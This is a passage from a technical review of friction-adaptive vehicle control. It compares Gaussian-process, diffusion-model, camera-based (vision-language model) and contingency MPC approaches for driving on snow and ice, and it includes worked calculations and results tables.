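| Full tyre curve, without uncertainty | 0.92 | 557 |
| Stiffness only, with uncertainty | 1.25 | 2.72 |
| Stiffness only, without uncertainty | 1.74 | 2.83 |
| Fixed snow values | 3.33 | 4.39 |
| True tyre curve (impossible in practice) | 0.71 | 1.68 |

At 19 m/s, the safety margins made the full-curve controller slightly worse. At 22 m/s, the controller became unstable without them, with a cost of 72,626 in its worst run. The stiffness estimator stayed stable even without margins because it underestimates the force available from a tyre that is working hard. The tyre's curve flattens under these conditions, which makes the fitted line less steep and lowers the predicted force.

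In these simulations, the controller and the simulated car used the same equations of motion. A more demanding test used CarSim, a detailed commercial vehicle simulator, at a target speed of 18 m/s. The controller with fixed asphalt values became unstable when the road changed to snow after about 21 s. The controller with fixed snow values followed the path well but drove conservatively, and its cost function value was over 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for the adaptive controller. This agrees with the improvement of "more than six times" that *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Predictive Control for Trajectory Tracking of Autonomous Vehicles* (Vaskov, Quirynen and colleagues, 2022) reports.

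All three controllers had the same target speed, so the snow-tuned controller's caution did not mean slower driving. Despite its caution, it crossed the lane limits at both speeds in the 200-run tests, while the full-curve controller with uncertainty never did.

Vaskov and colleagues placed the surface change on a straight, where the estimator could not detect it, so the car began its first lane change on snow with the asphalt curve still in its model. The slip angles grew larger than usual, and from this data the estimator learned the new curve within about a second.

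On an automotive test computer with a 900 MHz processor, estimation and planning together took 29 ms on average and 43 ms at worst. This fits within the 50 ms between plans, but the test planned only 1 s ahead, instead of the 2 s used in the main simulations. Vaskov and colleagues report that computing time grows linearly. If so, planning 2 s ahead would take about 52 ms on average and 81 ms at worst, so it would need a faster processor.

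### The excitation problem

On the straight, more computing power would not have helped the estimator. Engineers call the missing ingredient excitation, meaning enough tyre slip for different surfaces to produce measurably different forces. The brush model shows how much is needed. Let s be the slip angle as a fraction of the angle at which the tyre slides completely. Then

share of grip in use = 1 − (1 − s)³

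change in force per unit of μ = F_z(3s² − 2s³)

where F_z is the load. At small slip, the effect of μ on the force grows with the square of the slip, so a tyre working half as hard reveals only about a quarter as much.

The next table converts this into errors in the estimated μ. The second column assumes one acceleration measurement with noise of 0.2 m/s², the value used in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*. The third assumes the controller's value for tyre stiffness is 5% wrong on a road with μ = 0.9.

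| Share of grip in use | Error in μ from noise | Error in μ from wrong stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.03 |

At 10%, the measurement is useless because μ rarely exceeds 1. Averaging many measurements reduces the error from noise but not the error from an incorrect stiffness value. These figures also understate the error because they are based on an exactly known slip angle.

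Ice is detectable at lower forces than asphalt. A gentle turn at 1 m/s² uses 11% of the grip at μ = 0.9 but 68% at μ = 0.15, so an estimator can sometimes detect ice in a turn that would provide almost no information about friction on a dry road. If the car completes the turn normally, μ must be at least 0.10, which doesn't rule out ice.

Learning continuously from uninformative data can be worse than not learning. In the simulated drive of *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, four standard estimators had mean errors in μ of 0.26 to 0.29, partly because noise made their estimates drift during gentle driving. Excluding tyres whose slip was too small to distinguish from noise reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.14. An offline method had a mean error of 0.05, but it also used measurements recorded after the car had passed each point, so it can only help later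 cars.

*Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025) compared simulated data with different maximum slip values and could not derive a general minimum for the slip needed to learn the tyre curve. A car can create this slip itself by applying extra driving or braking torque, as in *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024).

The safety margins in Vaskov and colleagues' controller discourage slip angles where the tyre forces are uncertain, even though data from those angles would improve the estimator most. In the simulations, repeated lane changes forced the car to reach those angles anyway.

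### A lap over five slippery sections

A fast lap also provides plenty of excitation. Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) tested an adaptive controller on a simulated track 2,411 m long, where the car had to accelerate and brake hard. Their estimator learns from the forward force at the rear wheels. With slip ratio κ and combined slip σ, the brush model becomes

F_x = Cκ − C²κσθ₁ + C³κσ²θ₂

where C is the tyre stiffness, θ₁ = 1/(3μF_z) and θ₂ = 1/(27μ²F_z²). The unknown values θ₁ and θ₂ only multiply known quantities, so the estimator can use a form of least squares, with no need for a Gaussian process or particles.

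This formula is valid only until the tyre slides completely. A monitor therefore checks how much the force still rises with slip. When this slope becomes too low, the controller stops learning and gradually lowers its grip estimate towards the minimum set for it. The gradual change matters because a sudden drop could leave the planner with no path from the car's current state that satisfies the new limits.

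The adaptive controller started with an estimate of μ = 1.0, which was correct for the first 23 m of dry road but far too high for the first slippery section, where μ was 0.3. Zhou and colleagues compared it with three controllers that kept μ fixed.

| Controller | Result | Largest distance from path | Largest heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, fixed μ = 1.0 | Crashed at 200 m | At least 6 m | 22.7° |
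| Wet, fixed μ = 0.6 | Crashed at 262 m | At least 6 m | 21.0° |
| Icy, fixed μ = 0.3 | Finished in 202.7 s | 0.78 m | 5.5° |
| Adaptive | Finished in 153.2 s | 0.77 m | 5.4° |

The controller set for ice was as accurate as the adaptive one but took 32% longer. This clearly shows that learning helps, but not that it happens quickly. The controller set for a dry road crashed 177 m after the slippery road began, so the adaptive one had a long distance in which to correct the same mistaken assumption. Even the shortest of the five sections was 374 m long. Zhou and colleagues report that the estimate dropped sharply after friction fell, but they don't report how long adaptation took.

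The mathematical guarantee covers only forward speed, which stays within 0.05 m/s of the plan even if the friction estimate never converges. It does not cover whether the car stays in its lane. It holds only if friction and disturbances have known bounds, the tyres have not saturated, and the road can supply the commanded force.

The last condition is difficult to meet on ice. The controller reserves 1,386 N of the rear tyres' force for correcting speed errors. At μ = 0.2, the lowest value the controller allows, those tyres may supply as little as 1,592 N, which leaves about 200 N for planned braking or acceleration. At μ = 0.1, a normal value for ice, they would supply only about 800 N, which is less than the reserve.

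### SPLIT: ten seconds of data on a real car

The Gaussian process has also worked on a real vehicle, in a different role. *SPLIT* (Li, Huang and Li, 2026) kept a fixed physical tyre model and used a Gaussian process to learn a correction to its predictions, based on the front and rear slip angles and the motor torque. It divided the possible combinations of these three values into small cells and stored at most ten measurements in each, so an update took less than 0.2 ms.

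An electric test chassis drove a standard double lane change at 14 m/s. On the first run, it hit cones under the uncorrected controller, while SPLIT learned from less than 10 s of driving. On the second run, with the correction, it hit none. In another test, the vehicle had to brake from 14 to 5 m/s and change lanes within 20 m. With the uncorrected controller, its rear tyres slid and it hit cones on both sides. The corrected controller succeeded after learning from less than a minute of driving on a race course.

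All these tests took place on the same uniform cement surface, so SPLIT was adapting to errors in its tyre model, including how braking reduces cornering force, rather than to a change in friction. SPLIT also got a second attempt at the lane change, which a car that slides off an icy bend would not get.

The way SPLIT stores data could be a disadvantage after a friction jump. When a cell is full, whether a new measurement replaces an old one depends on their slip angles and torque, not on their age or the measured force. If the car reaches ice with many cells full of dry-road measurements, a new measurement at a similar slip angle may add too little variety to replace any of them. The correction would then still rely partly on dry-road data.

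### Seconds of learning, metres of ice

Ice patches vary in length. One in the shade of a few trees might cover 10 m of road, while a frozen bridge deck can extend for several tens of metres. Vaskov and colleagues' estimator needs one second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m. SPLIT uses ten seconds of data, in which a car at the 14 m/s of its lane-change test travels up to 140 m.

In the worked example, the car crosses the 10 m patch of ice in about half a second, enough time for the estimator to receive 50 sets of measurements and the controller to make ten new plans. The measurements would be informative from the start because the car is already cornering hard. No controller could prevent the car from running about 0.4 m wide in that time, but partial learning could prevent the extra steering that makes the car turn in sharply when the front wheels return to dry asphalt. The estimator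 would then have to relearn the dry curve, starting from one it had only partly corrected for ice.

On a 50 m bridge deck, the estimator would converge with 30 m of ice still ahead. By then, the car in the example bend would be 1.5 m off its line. Vaskov and colleagues kept the target speed constant in their tests, so the results don't show whether the controller would slow down for the rest of the ice.

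## Diffusion models of uncertain tyre behaviour

The Gaussian process in Vaskov and colleagues' controller represents uncertainty as a symmetric spread around its estimate, but uncertainty about a road often has a different shape. For example, measurements from a gentle bend on a frosty morning may fit either dry asphalt (μ = 0.9) or ice (μ = 0.15), while a value halfway between is unlikely. The average, about 0.5, is wrong for both surfaces. A diffusion model can represent both possibilities because it generates many separate samples.

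In *One Model to Drift Them All*, Djeumou, Lew and colleagues (2024) used such guesses to make two full-size cars drift. Song used them to keep simulated cars from sliding.

### How a diffusion model makes a guess

Diffusion models are best known for generating images, but the same method can generate a handful of numbers. In training, a program takes a value from the data and mixes in random noise:

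noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

The original is almost intact when a is close to 1 and almost gone when a is close to 0. A neural network receives the noisy value, the noise level and a description of the situation, called the condition, and learns to estimate the noise.

The program generates a guess by starting from pure noise, removing a small part of the noise that the network estimates, adding a little fresh noise and repeating. Song's version takes 50 steps. If half the training data for a condition come from μ = 0.9 and half from μ = 0.15, the guesses cluster around these two values. If the condition includes measurements that only ice can explain, nearly all the guesses are near 0.15.

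### One model for two drifting cars

Djeumou and colleagues' model generates the parameters of a vehicle model that combines physical equations with parts fitted to data. It learned from recordings of different vehicles in different environments, without labels for the car, tyre or surface. One control cycle works roughly like this:

1. The sensors supply recent measurements of the car's motion.
2. With these as its condition, the diffusion model generates tyre and vehicle parameters that could explain them.
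3. MPC uses the parameters to plan commands that keep the car close to the intended drift.
4. The next cycle starts with new measurements and new parameters.

The physics-embedded network of Kim and colleagues also estimated tyre constants from recent history, but it produced a single set. The diffusion model can keep several different sets as possibilities until measurements rule some of them out.

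One diffusion model reliably drifted both a Toyota Supra and a Lexus LC 500 on different tyres. Djeumou and colleagues report that it matched expert models made for each task and outperformed them in unfamiliar conditions. They describe the roads as "varying", and Song's overview of earlier controllers lists dry and wet surfaces and at least two kinds of tyre. Neither description includes a tracking error or a run in which the surface changed. Tests on dry and wet roads also don't cover the much lower friction of snow and ice.

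Drifting also makes friction unusually easy to infer, because the rear tyres slide all the time. A model that works in a drift therefore might not detect ice before an ordinary car begins to slide.

The diffusion model adapts through its inputs. Toyota Research Institute's *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024) instead describes a method that keeps updating a neural vehicle model during the drive. With this method, a production car could start and control a drift even after changes to the vehicle had made the original model inaccurate.

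### Drifting and avoiding a skid

In a steady drift, the sideslip angle, yaw rate and speed stay constant. *At the Limit* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calculates such a state from three equations of motion with five unknowns: those three quantities, the steering angle and the rear-wheel driving force. Once the designer chooses a sideslip angle and a speed, the equations determine the other three.

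A car is unstable when its rear tyres are sliding. In normal driving, if the tail swings out a little, the rear slip angle grows, the rear tyres produce more sideways force and the car straightens. Sliding tyres cannot produce that extra force, so a small swing can keep growing unless the controller corrects it with steering and throttle.

Skill at drifting can help after a loss of grip because a sudden change in friction can push a car into the same region as drifting does, where the tyres no longer respond in proportion to slip. A model trained on drifts has data from that region, and its controller has a way of steering there. Toyota's *Test Car Drifts Autonomously on a Closed Course* describes this state as "skidding but still controllable" and reports that a Supra's controller could move smoothly from drifting to normal grip driving while taking the edges of the road into account. A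 car that has slid on ice needs the same transition to return to normal driving.

But a drift controller tries to maintain a large sideslip angle, while a road car should keep it small. The Supra in Broadbent and colleagues' experiment drifted at 40°. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide takes up

4.5 × sin 40° + 1.8 × cos 40° ≈ 4.3 m

of road width at that angle, more than a 3.5 m lane. At 6° it takes up 2.3 m. Drifting doesn't increase the available grip either, so it can't keep the car in the worked example on its line.

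### Three limits for a car that should not slide

Song's controller adds a correction to the driver's steering and doesn't use the brakes. It also uses MPC, with a simple linear vehicle model, and tries to keep the car within three limits:

|β| ≤ 6°

|ℓr/v − β| ≤ 4°

|r| ≤ μg/v

Here β is the sideslip angle, r the yaw rate, v the speed and ℓ the distance from the centre of gravity to the rear axle. The second limit restricts the slip angle of the rear tyres, so that they keep some force in reserve. The third follows from the grip limit, because a car in a steady turn has a sideways acceleration of v × r. At 20 m/s, the third limit allows a yaw rate of 28° per second for μ = 1 and 5.6° per second for μ = 0.2. The controller may exceed all three limits, but with a penalty.

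Within these limits, the car should turn as fast as the driver's steering requests. The usual formula for the requested yaw rate is

r_lin = vδ / (L + Kv²)

where δ is the steering angle, L the wheelbase and K a constant that describes how strongly the car understeers. The formula assumes that tyre force keeps growing with slip, so it asks for too much near the limit. At 21.2 m/s and a steering angle of 4.4°, it gives 45.7° per second.

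The diffusion model learns how far the real yaw rate differs from this formula at each speed and steering angle. Song averages 64 guesses and adds the result to the target:

r_target = r_lin + average difference

In the example, the average difference is −29.2° per second, which lowers the target to 16.5°.

The spread of the guesses tightens the limits. As in Vaskov and colleagues' controller, each limit b becomes b − 1.645s, where s is the uncertainty of the quantity in question. The yaw-rate limit has two sources of uncertainty, so its rule is

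|r| ≤ μg/v − (0.41s + 1.645σ)

where s is the uncertainty of the predicted yaw rate and σ the spread of the yaw rates that the car might achieve for the driver's command. Suppose s is 2° per second and σ is 4°. At 20 m/s and μ = 1, the limit then falls from 28.1° to 20.7° per second.

### What the mean and the spread contribute

Song tested four cars in a fairly simple simulator and in CarMaker, which is more detailed. The next table shows how much each part reduced the median peak sideslip angle across the test manoeuvres. The ranges cover the four cars.

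| Simulator | Mean only | Spread only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 24–64% | 18–55% | 36–66% |
| CarMaker | 47–81% | 6–64% | 72–84% |

The mean usually contributes more, and on slippery roads the difference is much greater. In one CarMaker test, the driver suddenly turns the front wheels by about 4° at 80 km/h on a surface with μ of about 0.3. These were the peak sideslip angles:

| Car | No correction | Spread only | Mean only |
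|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan | 99.5° | 109.9° | 0.46° |
| Compact car | 12.9° | 12.9° | 0.19° |
| Sports car | 124.8° | 109.8° | 0.29° |
| SUV | 109.5° | 109.2° | 0.63° |

The spread alone prevented none of the spins. A margin on the limits doesn't correct an impossible target, so the controller keeps steering for yaw that the tyres can't produce. In the sedan's double lane change on the same surface, the spread alone raised the peak from 7.9° to 14.5°. The mean alone lowered it to 1.6°, and using both lowered it to 0.25°, so the spread can help once the target is realistic.

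A car can have a small sideslip angle without going where the driver wanted. In the sudden steering test, which has no prescribed path, a car could keep the angle small by hardly turning. In the two lane-change tests, which do have a path, the largest distance from it in the simple simulator was typically 2.1 m without correction, 2.0 m with the mean and 2.6 m with both parts. In CarMaker, whose simulated driver follows the path better, the full controller did not increase the distance.

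In one test on a slippery surface, the driver steered back and forth at up to about once a second, and the sedan and the SUV spun under every version of the controller. Song attributes this to the manoeuvre, which requires more sideways force than the surface can supply, and leaves the test out of the medians. The explanation is reasonable, but a frightened driver on ice can also steer in a way that requires too much force. In the other 36 CarMaker cases, the full controller kept the sideslip angle below 6°.

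Song also replaced the diffusion model with a Gaussian process and kept everything else the same. The SUV still spun in the sudden steering test. Song attributes this to the Gaussian process smoothing out the lopsided errors near the grip limit, where a saturated tyre can give less grip than expected but hardly more. In the simple simulator, the diffusion model's advantage was only weakly significant. The comparison also somewhat favoured the diffusion model, which learned from all four cars together, while each Gaussian process learned from one. Training the Gaussian process on the pooled data closed about half of the gap for the compact car, the only one for which Song reports this check.

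The lopsided errors also make the tightening rule's margin too small. Song found that covering 95% of the guesses typically required a factor of 1.75 instead of 1.645, and up to 3.1 near the limit, so the margin can be about half the size it should be where grip is running out. The training settings may add another error. After Song's 50 noising steps, √a is still about 0.78, so much of the original value remains, but generation starts from pure noise. This mismatch can pull the guesses towards the overall average of the data.

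### Fast enough, but only in simulation

Running 50 steps for each of 64 guesses in every control cycle would take time, so Song ran them in advance and stored the averages and spreads of the guesses in a table. While driving, the controller only looks up the entry for the current speed and steering angle.

Song timed 12,000 control steps on an embedded car computer. They took 3.1 ms on average and 4.08 ms at most, well within the 10 ms available. The test used a recorded drive, with no car or simulator responding to the commands, and 4.08 ms is the longest time observed, not a proven maximum. Such speeds are also possible without a table. In work by He and colleagues, a related generative model chose drift commands directly, in four steps and 0.5 ms on a small computer, though they tested the driving only on a simulated F1TENTH car.

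The stability results are also from simulation only, and Song trained a new diffusion model for each simulator. Each model was trained on the same four cars it was tested on, and on six of the seven types of manoeuvre. The large reductions therefore show what the method can do when the training data closely match the test. To train a model for a real car, engineers would have to record driving near the limit on slippery roads or accept a simulator's errors, which can be large. As described earlier, the simpler simulator failed to reproduce the sedan's spin.

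There is some evidence of transfer within simulation. The sedan's sideslip angle stayed below 1.4° in three dry-road manoeuvres with a less grippy tyre and 280 kg of extra load, a combination absent from the training data. When Song left one car out of training, the learned correction transferred well to the three lighter cars but poorly to the heavy SUV, although no car spun in the simple simulator.

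### A controller that always assumes μ = 1

The controller uses a friction coefficient of μ = 1 on every surface. The diffusion model doesn't take friction as an input, and its training data mix dry and slippery roads. Song chose this because a friction estimate that suddenly switched to a wrong value would abruptly move the limits. Each test was on either a dry or a slippery surface, and Song describes none in which friction changed suddenly.

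In the worked example, the car reaches the ice at 20 m/s with its steering unchanged. The controller looks up the same table entry as before, so its target and margins stay the same. It has no old friction estimate to correct, which avoids a delay, but it also doesn't detect the ice. As with the mixed recordings earlier, a single prediction can't fit both surfaces. It must be wrong by at least 4.2° per second on one of them, which is half the gap between the 14° per second that the bend requires and the 5.6° per second that the ice allows.

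The yaw-rate limit is of little help. With μ = 1 it allows 28° per second, and after the invented tightening above it still allows 20.7°. The controller also reduces the tyre stiffness in its model as the car uses more grip:

stiffness factor = √(1 − (a_total/μg)²)

where a_total is the measured acceleration. At 1.96 m/s², all that the ice can give, an assumed μ of 1 results in a factor of 0.98. The model treats the tyres as almost unstressed although they have nothing left. With the correct value of 0.2, the factor would fall to the minimum that Song set, 0.45.

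Song plans to add a learned friction estimate, which could correct both values but could also be out of date. An estimate of 0.9 left over from the dry road would allow a yaw rate of 25° per second on the ice, hardly better than the fixed value. After the ice, an estimate still at 0.2 would hold the yaw rate close to 5.6° per second on dry asphalt, unless the optimiser exceeded the limit despite the penalty. Even if the car had stopped drifting outwards, one second at this yaw rate would put it another 1.5 m wide of its line, as much as a second on the ice.

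## Slowing down before the slippery patch

Song's controller steers the same way on ice as on asphalt because it has no information about the surface. A camera could provide some of that information before the wheels reach the ice, while the car can still brake well.

For this purpose, *VLM-CASE* (July 2026) uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture. This network is the only learned part of the system. The controller uses MPC with a physical vehicle model, and engineers wrote its safety limits by hand.

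### From a camera image to a lower speed

The researchers took Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, and trained it further on 8,448 labelled images from the CARLA simulator. The system then works as follows:

1. Every two seconds, the network receives an image from the front camera and returns four labels: road surface (dry, wet or snow), weather, time of day and artificial lighting.
2. A table converts the surface label into a friction coefficient μ. On the simulated roads, μ was 0.8 when dry, 0.4 when wet and 0.2 on snow. The other labels give a visibility score, which sets an extra distance to the car in front.
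3. MPC keeps every planned command inside the friction circle for this μ.
4. When MPC scores a plan, it adds a penalty for taking a bend too fast.

The formula for the penalty is

penalty = w Σ max(0, v²/R − ημg)²

where v is the planned speed, R the radius of the bend at that point and w a weight. The constant η, between 0 and 1, is the share of the grip that the designer allows for cornering. The penalty therefore starts above a speed of

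v = √(ημgR)

This speed halves when friction falls to a quarter of its value. In the 80 m bend of the worked example, with an invented η of 0.8, it is 22 m/s on the dry road, 16 m/s on the wet road and 11 m/s on snow.

The formula uses the curvature of the road ahead, so the car can slow down before the bend if its plan reaches far enough. On a road that is snowy throughout, slowing from 20 to 11 m/s takes at least 70 m and 4.5 s.

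### Eighteen runs on snow

The researchers tested the system in CARLA on two maps, with target speeds of 40 to 60 km/h on one and 70 to 90 km/h on the other. Every controller completed all the dry and wet runs when there was no other traffic. On snow, the results differed:

| Controller | Runs completed | Mean speed in completed runs | Mean distance from lane centre | Smallest gap to lane edge (average) |
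|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base MPC | 6 of 18 | 48.7 km/h | 0.06 m | −0.07 m |
| Safety limits with μ fixed at 0.8 | 6 of 18 | 48.7 km/h | 0.05 m | −0.14 m |
| Safety limits with μ from the camera | 18 of 18 | 44.0 km/h | 0.20 m | 0.18 m |

A negative gap means the car crossed the edge. The second controller had the same safety limits as the third but did no better than the base version, so the third controller's improvement came from the correct friction value.

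The failing controllers seem to follow the lane more accurately only because a run ended as soon as the car left its lane. Their averages mostly cover the easy driving before that point, while the adapted controller's average covers every bend at every speed.

The mean speeds are misleading for a similar reason. The 48.7 km/h mean covers only runs at the lowest target speed on each map (40 and 70 km/h), while the 44.0 km/h mean also includes runs with targets of up to 90 km/h. It is fairer to compare the adapted controller's 44.0 km/h on snow with its own mean of 58.8 km/h on dry road, over the same routes and targets. It drove 25% slower on snow.

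In a harder test, a car in front braked to a stop on the snowy road. The base controller succeeded in 1 of 18 runs, the one with μ fixed at 0.8 succeeded in 9, and the adapted one succeeded in all 18. A version that adapted only μ and ignored visibility also succeeded every time.

Another controller, VLM-MPC, used a vision-language model to choose its speed and following distance but had no friction limit. It kept well back from the car in front, yet completed only 9 of the 18 runs because it took bends too fast. This suggests that recognising snow helps little unless the controller uses that information to limit tyre force. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the researchers had to add their own simple steering controller to VLM-MPC.

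### One label for the whole road

Each scenario had a single road surface, and the study describes no change in friction during a run, so this was a changed-friction test. It also could not show the effect of delay, because an old image of a uniformly snowy road still gives the right label.

The controller runs 20 times a second and uses the latest available label. Analysing an image takes 1.18 s. If a slippery patch comes into view just after the camera has taken an image, the camera takes the next image two seconds later. The label for that image is ready about 3.2 s after the patch appeared. At 20 m/s, the car has travelled about 64 m by then.

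A second difficulty is that the system applies one value of μ to the entire plan. If the label changes to snow while the car is still on dry road, the friction circle limits braking to 1.96 m/s². Slowing from 20 m/s to the worked example's safe speed of 12.5 m/s then takes 62 m, the same distance as on the ice itself, although the tyres could do it in 14 m on the dry road. With the delay included, the camera would have to recognise the patch from about 126 m away.

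A change of label in the middle of a dry bend could be worse. The car in the worked example needs 5.0 m/s² to stay in its lane, and the new limit would allow less than half that, so no command could satisfy both the friction limit and the lane limit. Svensson and colleagues' truck avoided this problem because its map stored a separate friction value for each part of the track.

### What a camera can and cannot see

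The trained network identified the surface correctly in 99.4% of 1,056 test images, up from 84.5% before the extra training. But all the images came from CARLA, which has no built-in snow, so the researchers laid a texture of snow and slush over the road.

Networks have also classified camera images of real roads accurately. *RoadFormer* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports 96.5% accuracy for a network that distinguishes dry, wet, water-covered, snowy and icy roads. Accuracy was 92.5% with 27 classes that also describe the road's material and unevenness. Most errors were between dry and wet roads or between wet and water-covered ones. The training and test images came from the same collection of a million photographs, so the results are little evidence of how accurate the network would be on unfamiliar roads or with other cameras.

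*Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a stricter test with roadside cameras in New York State. Accuracy was 81.5% on cameras that were not in the training data, even though the method also used weather data. The two tasks are too different for the gap in accuracy to measure the effect of a new location, but the lower figure is a better guide to what a car might achieve in an unfamiliar place.

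Even a correct label leaves μ uncertain. Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2025), in *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation*, trained a network on 1,538 km of driving in Finland. It classified the surface correctly in 94.9% of cases. For each part of the image, the method combines the probabilities of the classes with the range of grip values recorded for each class:

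p(μ) = Σ p_c × q_c(μ)

where p_c is the probability of class c and q_c(μ) describes how often each grip value occurred on that surface. The result includes a lower bound that the true grip should exceed 95% of the time. This makes it possible to mark a slippery patch separately from the road around it, whereas the network in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023) predicts one friction value per image.

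On three drives on other days and roads, the grip exceeded the bound in 88.8%, 99.6% and 97.7% of cases. Four methods that predicted grip directly from the image were less dependable. Their bounds missed the 95% target in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the lowest result was 67.5%.

The grip estimates on these drives were typically off by about 0.1, which matters little on dry asphalt. But on ice with μ = 0.2, an estimate of 0.3 raises the calculated cornering speed by 22%. The reference values also came from an optical sensor with a similar expected error, not from tyre forces.

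Thin, clear ice, known as black ice, is the hardest case. *Radar-Based Road Surface Classification Using Range-Fast Fourier Transform Learning Models* reports that it caused 3,944 accidents and 95 deaths in South Korea between 2019 and 2023, and describes it as visually indistinguishable from the road. Optical sensors also work much worse at night and in bad weather. A thermal camera measures only temperature, so it has difficulty distinguishing a frozen road from a cold one.

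None of the three camera studies from 2025 gives a separate accuracy for clear ice. Wang and colleagues' 96.5% accuracy includes an ice class, but visible ice may be much easier to recognise than clear ice. The New York study has no ice class. When people label the images, someone who can't see the ice will label the road as dry or wet, and the network will learn to do the same. Maanpää and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their labels from the optical sensor.

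*VLM-CASE* has no ice label either, and its instructions define snow by a visible cover of snow or slush. It would probably classify black ice as dry or wet and set μ to 0.8 or 0.4. The formal safety limits would still apply, but they would be based on the wrong friction value.

A weather forecast can help where the camera fails. Jang (2026), in *Preventing Black Ice Caused by Freezing Rain and Frost*, predicted black ice on rural highways from atmospheric data alone. About 99% of the model's warnings were correct, and it found about 99% of the icy cases. Jang intended the warnings for road maintenance crews. A car could use them too, but a forecast for a highway would not locate a 10 m patch in the shade of trees.

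A car may therefore know only that ice is possible. An average μ would then be wrong for both the icy and the ice-free surface, as on the frosty morning described earlier. A cautious lower bound doesn't solve the problem, because it can make the car drive as if the whole road were frozen. If there is a 10% chance of ice with μ around 0.2, for example, a bound meant to hold 95% of the time is also about 0.2.

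### Planning for grip and for ice at once

In every cycle, the contingency MPC controller of Alsterda and colleagues calculates a normal plan using the expected friction and an emergency plan using the friction of ice. The normal plan follows the lane centre smoothly. The emergency plan must keep the car stable and on the road, but need not be comfortable or stay close to the lane centre.

The two plans must share their first command but may differ in all later ones. The car carries out only the shared command, which leaves it in a position where the emergency plan can still work if the road turns out to be icy. If the road stays grippy, the car continues normally.

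*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Alsterda and Gerdes, 2021) illustrates the advantage with a simple problem. At each step, a point moves forward one unit and can also move sideways by a distance u, with a penalty of u². A barrier may rise ten steps ahead, and if it does, the point must be one unit to the side when it gets there. A worst-case controller assumes the barrier will rise and spreads the sideways movement evenly over the ten steps, so its first move is 0.1 units.

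The contingency controller plans for both outcomes. If the barrier rises, nine steps remain after the shared first move to cover the distance 1 − u. If it stays down, no further movement is necessary. With a weight P on the emergency plan, the total cost is

u² + P(1 − u)²/9

which is lowest at

u = P/(P + 9)

For P = 0.25, the first move is 0.027, about a quarter of the worst-case move. At P = 1 the two controllers make the same moves, and at P = 0 the point doesn't move until it has to. In simulation, even the P = 0 controller had a lower average cost than the worst-case controller unless the probability of the barrier rising exceeded 84%.

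The controller saves effort by postponing most of the movement until it detects whether the barrier is rising. P doesn't have to be an accurate probability, because an escape must exist whatever the value of P. P only determines how far the controller prepares in advance and how abrupt the escape may be.

Postponing action is safe only if there will still be time to act later. The barrier rises gradually, and Alsterda and Gerdes warn that the method may not suit obstacles that appear instantly. Ice takes effect as soon as the tyres touch it, so the emergency plan has to work even if the ice begins at the next step.

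The parabola of Klomp, Lidberg and Gordon shows how much speed this could save in the worked example. From their formulas, the smallest possible distance that a car runs wide is

d = R(1 − c)² / (2c), with c = v_lim²/v²

where v_lim is again 12.5 m/s. A worst-case rule that follows the lane centre would allow exactly this speed. An emergency plan can also use the 0.85 m of free space beside the car, which raises the limit to 13.5 m/s. If the car first moves to the inside of the lane, the limit is about 13.9 m/s.

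The gain is small because this calculation allows for ice that never ends. If engineers know that any patch is at most 10 m long, the car can enter it at 20 m/s and, as calculated earlier, barely stay in its lane. A rule that assumes ice everywhere would still limit the car to 12.5 m/s. The benefit of the second plan therefore depends on how precisely engineers can describe the ice the car might meet.

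### Tests with ice and uncertain friction

Alsterda and colleagues tested their controller in the left turn where the car had slid off the course under an ordinary MPC. With the contingency version, at the same speed of 5 m/s, the car first moved towards the outside of the lane and then steered in early, which made the turn gentler. On the polished ice, it went only 20 cm beyond the edge. When the turn had only snow, the car took a similar path and then returned to the lane centre, so the unnecessary caution led to a small detour.

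Planning took 11 ms on average and 16 ms at worst, compared with an average of 4.5 ms for the ordinary controller. The car still crossed the edge partly because the controller approximated the tyre curve by straight lines, which quickly become inaccurate on ice. Some plans therefore relied on more force than the tyres could produce. The limits were also soft, so a plan could exceed them and incur a penalty.

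Alsterda and colleagues fixed the speed in advance, and the controller could only steer. They acknowledge that slowing down may have been the simplest solution. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a better line through the turn, but it did not test whether the method would choose a suitable speed.

A later test by Alsterda and Gerdes had the same restriction. The test car approached a parked car at 12 m/s, and the controller had advance information that the parked car's door might open. With P = 0.25, the test car moved about 11 cm away from the lane centre before the door opened, then steered round the door. With P = 0, the test car stayed on its path until the door began to move, then had to turn the steering at the maximum rate.

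*Contingent Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Collision Imminent Steering in Uncertain Environments* (Dallas, Wurts and colleagues, 2020) combined two plans with an estimate of μ that changed during the drive. A simulated car was travelling round a highway bend at 35 m/s when an obstacle appeared 55 m ahead. Even stopping at 1 g would have taken 62.4 m, so the car had to change lanes. The researchers assumed that friction changed suddenly when the obstacle appeared.

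One plan used a lower bound for μ and the other an upper bound. The distance between the bounds was a multiple of the estimate's standard deviation, σ. The next table shows how often the controller found a safe manoeuvre for different true friction values and initial estimates.

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Initial estimate of μ, never updated | 29.2% |
| Best current estimate | 67.9% |
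| Two plans, estimate ± 1σ | 78.3% |
| Two plans, estimate ± 2σ | 64.1% |
| Two plans, estimate ± 3σ | 48.1% |

Updating the friction estimate made the largest difference. In one example, hard steering helped the estimate move from 0.8 to within 2% of the true value of 0.6 in less than 250 ms, or under 9 m of road.

Widening the friction range reduced the success rate. Below a μ of about 0.5, no manoeuvre could avoid the obstacle and keep the car on the road, even with perfect knowledge of the friction. When the range's lower bound fell below this value, the emergency plan had no solution and the optimiser failed, even though the real road had enough grip. The tests covered friction values from about 0.5 to 0.9, which correspond to wet and dry roads rather than ice.

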